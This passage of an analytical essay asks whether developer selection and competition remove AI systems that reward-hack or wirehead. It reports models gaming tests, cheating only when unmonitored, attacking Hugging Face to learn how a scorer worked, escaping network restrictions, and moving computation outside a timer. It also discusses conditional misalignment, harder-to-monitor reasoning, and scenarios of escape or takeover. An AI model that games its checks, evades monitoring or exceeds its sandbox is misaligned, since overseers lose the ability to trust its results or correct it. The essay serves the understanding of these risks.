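The fall in the top row probably overstates the improvement. Anthropic chose those tasks because Sonnet 3.7 had cheated on them, so almost any other model would have looked better. The hidden tests show a smaller fall, a little under half. They may have caught cheating that the monitor missed, though a solution can also fail them because of an honest mistake.

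The instruction not to cheat made the clearest difference. Sonnet 3.7 ignored it, but the newer models often followed it. When given the instruction, Opus 4 told the user about the planted error in the integral task. Without it, both newer models still cheated on half of the impossible tasks.

Sonnet 3.7 also shows that a model can reach the market despite reward hacking. It cheated noticeably more than the previous version of Claude, but Anthropic sold it and corrected the fault in the next generation. Customers will still pay for a model that usually does good work and sometimes cheats. Developers and competition therefore remove systems that do nothing much more reliably than systems that cheat when a task is too hard.

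Developers now routinely test for reward hacking. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* lists it among the safety evaluations, alongside the model's ability to help make dangerous weapons. Some fixes came after release. Cursor began to count Composer's broken commands as failures, and OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused certain training of its most advanced models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how their scorer worked. It used the time to better isolate its training systems, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August.

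Release delays like these shouldn't count as proof that developers remove systems that wirehead. OpenAI slowed the release of its upcoming model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), which is a concern about too much capability rather than wireheading.

OpenAI reported that the released version of GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. It credited changes to training, from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning.

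Competition can also work against such repairs. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public, and the pause could put OpenAI behind Anthropic. A laboratory that spends longer looking for hidden faults is delayed, and its customers may never notice the difference.

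### Cheating that testers don't see

Selection can act only on behaviour that somebody observes. Suppose a laboratory trains 100 versions of a model. Ten stop working once they have corrupted their reward, ten cheat openly, ten cheat only when they detect no monitoring, and 70 are honest. The laboratory's tests catch all ten that stop working and nine that cheat openly, but none that hide their cheating.

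The laboratory keeps 81 versions, of which 11 cheat. The share of faulty versions has fallen from 30% to about 14%, but hidden cheats have gone from a third of the faulty versions to ten of the remaining 11. If the laboratory also prefers the highest scores, and the hidden cheats score better than the honest versions, it may well release a hidden cheat.

A model doesn't have to plan its concealment for this to happen. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can also make it behave badly in unrelated situations, for example by lying or giving dangerous advice. Developers have several ways to suppress this known side effect, and Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested in *Conditional misalignment* whether the bad behaviour was really gone.

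In one experiment, researchers trained versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of ordinary helpful conversations and programs with security holes that the user hadn't asked for. They then gave the models the usual test, which asks general questions such as what the model would wish for. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure programs, GPT-4o gave bad answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 no more than about 2%.

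The researchers then asked the same questions but told the models to format their answers to look like computer code. The rate of bad answers rose to 25% for GPT-4o and 43% for GPT-4.1. When insecure programs made up only 20% of the training data, the rates were still 22% and 31%.

Subject matter could have the same effect as format. One model was trained on a mixture in which a fifth of the recipes were poisonous fish dishes. It gave no bad answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were bad when the person was on a fishing trip.

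Further training on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour didn't remove the fault either. Telling the model during training that the bad behaviour was acceptable for the task, a method Anthropic has used in training its own models, also didn't remove it. The model then behaved well on ordinary questions, but could misbehave when a prompt resembled what it had been told, even if the prompt meant the opposite.

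Dubiński and colleagues call their set-up small-scale and artificial. Their models learned by imitating examples, not from reward, and they didn't wirehead. The countermeasures made bad behaviour rarer even where they didn't remove it, and the method worked better when a model trained on its own answers. Still, the results show how an ordinary repair can produce a model that passes its developer's tests but keeps the fault in situations the tests don't cover.

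A similar gap appeared in a more advanced model. *Section 4a*, from an online digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated less than every earlier one on tests designed to catch reward hacking. In about 0.01% of training episodes, however, it got around network restrictions to reach the internet and shorten its tasks. At that rate, a million episodes would include about 100 successes, and any that went undetected could earn reward.

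Mythos Preview also found tricks that no earlier model had used. In one test, it had to speed up a program for training language models. According to *Reward Hacking*, another page of the digest, it found a part of the program that wasn't timed and moved all the relevant calculation there, so its score rose although the training was no more efficient. In another test, it found the data that the grader would use and trained its forecasting program on them.

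Both tricks came from tests of automated AI research, which recursive self-improvement depends on. The trick with the clock is close to wireheading, since it made the measurement wrong. Anthropic evidently caught both, so selection could act on them. But developers design tests around the tricks they know, and a low score on such tests is weaker evidence about new ones.

Developers can also read a model's written reasoning to find cheating that its results don't reveal, though this may be getting harder. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model does better on alignment tests than its predecessor, but that its reasoning is harder to monitor.

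### Faults that people can't undo

Selection also requires that developers can still act when they notice a fault. They can withdraw a language model whose weights are on their own computers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. They don't get a second try with an agent that expects to be withdrawn and can resist, such as the wireheaded AI that guards its corrupted signal.

Even rare failures of this kind matter if they are permanent. If developers find 50 wireheading systems over several years, and each independently has a 1% chance of escaping their control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 39%. Developers have successfully repaired many systems, but those systems could not have stopped them, so these repairs are weak evidence of how often a more capable system would stop them.

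The reply is even weaker for a system that controls its own successors. The Anthropic developers who test a new Claude want it to work. But if an AI trains its successor, writes the tests and decides which version to keep, a corrupted score can pass all five steps. Nobody outside the process compares the successor with a better one unless a rival has built one or a person checks.

Competition could still remove such a line of machines. A line that grades itself generously will fall behind one that really improves, and its owners will eventually lose customers. But competition works more slowly than a failed test, and it needs at least one rival without the same fault. Laboratories learn from each other and train their models in similar ways, so they could all share the fault.

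For now, people direct most AI development, and they don't need a model to want a successor. People still supervise the 26% of research that Claude leads at Anthropic. If a model worked badly because it cared only about its score, its developers could retrain it, use another model, or write the code themselves. Its reluctance would slow the work but would be a motivational defeater only if the model decided whether to build a successor.

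The motives that matter now are therefore mostly human. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 was a small motivational defeater of the human kind, because people who could have continued training temporarily chose not to.

### One system that wants successors

Chalmers's reply about a single AI+ that values creating greater AI+ goes further than the argument from selection among many systems. If one such system is enough, all the others could wirehead without changing the result, unless some of them came first and could stop that one.

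A wireheaded system that was still active would have a reason to stop others from building more capable AI, because a more capable rival would threaten its corrupted signal more than its developers would. But the wireheading argument describes idle systems, which wouldn't stop anyone.

Chalmers gives a reason to doubt that controllers could keep up. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI nanny", an AI+ that would watch for attempts to build other AI+ and prevent them until people understood the risks. Chalmers objects that a nanny is much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. By the time somebody has built a nanny at one level, somebody else will probably have an ordinary AI at the next level up. A very large international project might avoid this problem, but he doubts that countries could coordinate one.

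The objection is weaker if the controllers are already in place and much more capable than any newcomer. So the order in which systems arrive could matter more than the number that wirehead. A system that values successors has the best chance if it appears early, when few other systems can restrain it.

### Would a cure for wireheading remove a brake?

If wireheading does stop some machines from becoming more intelligent, curing it may be unwise. On this view, an AI with a badly chosen goal is dangerous only if it pursues that goal in the world. For an AI that seeks reward, tampering with the reward is usually easier than doing anything that would harm people on a large scale, so it will tamper and go no further. Safety researchers who make AIs uninterested in tampering could therefore produce machines that become more intelligent but keep their other faults, so a little progress in safety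 could be worse than none.

The effect depends on what developers change. Anthropic's repairs to its training environments removed opportunities to cheat, but a reward-seeker in a repaired environment still wants reward. The software-writing AI in the earlier example tampered when tampering took 10 steps and improved itself when tampering took 200. Protecting the grader therefore lets a reward-seeker become more intelligent before it tampers. Its developers get a more useful system for longer, but the system is harder to stop when it does tamper.

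If training instead changes the goal so that the AI cares about the programs it writes, the AI won't tamper with its reward even when it can. Developers want this if the goal is good. But if the goal is slightly wrong, the AI has no easy way to satisfy it and may keep becoming more capable to pursue it.

But wireheading was never a very reliable brake on an intelligence explosion. A wireheaded AI that plans ahead may seek power to protect its reward signal, so it might not stop at tampering. If it did stop, its developers would switch it off and try another design, perhaps within weeks. The selection reply therefore counts against the brake as well as against the wireheading argument, because developers would remove the brake whenever it worked, so people would gain little more than a delay.

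Safety researchers couldn't preserve wireheading as a limit on self-improvement by leaving it unsolved, because companies sell AIs that do useful work and will protect their graders whether or not anyone worries about superintelligence. Researchers can influence whether those companies also check which goals the systems they keep have. The one benefit of wireheading is that developers who see it happen learn of a fault while the system is still weak enough to correct.

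### Drugs, evolution and silent civilisations

The argument that selection removes systems that wirehead resembles one from evolution. An animal that gave itself pleasure without eating or mating would leave few offspring, so the animals alive today descend from ones that rarely did so. Most people also pass up the similar shortcut that drugs offer.

The comparison supports the reply only in part. Natural selection has not made people immune to drugs, and it acts slowly when a fault does modest harm. Suppose that 90% of a population takes the shortcut, that children inherit the habit, and that those who take it leave half as many offspring as the others. After ten generations, fewer than 1% will take it. If they leave only 10% fewer offspring, about 76% still will. Competition is likewise slow to remove models that cheat a little, because they lose few customers.

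Developers can select much faster than this, because they can test many versions and deliberately correct a fault they understand. But their selection, like natural selection, favors desires that led to the selected result under past conditions, and those desires may stop producing it when conditions change. For example, people who know that natural selection shaped their desires still use contraception.

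Some people use the wireheading argument to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that astronomers have found no signs of intelligent life elsewhere even though there are enough stars to make this surprising. They suggest that every advanced civilisation, or the AI it builds, learns to satisfy itself directly and loses interest in exploring space.

The reply is that if most members of a civilisation wirehead, the others will have the remaining resources to themselves. Their descendants will tend to share whatever made them abstain, and some may travel to other stars. Wireheading would have to affect every group in every civilisation to explain why we see no sign of aliens, so a single group that abstained and had enough time could make the explanation fail.

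This reply fails if those who abstain from wireheading are not free to spread. A government or an AI that controlled an entire civilisation could choose wireheading for everyone, and if it defended that arrangement, no independent group would be left to spread. Likewise, selection against wireheading in AI on Earth works while many developers run many systems and can replace any of them, but it would stop working if one wireheaded system gained control over the rest.
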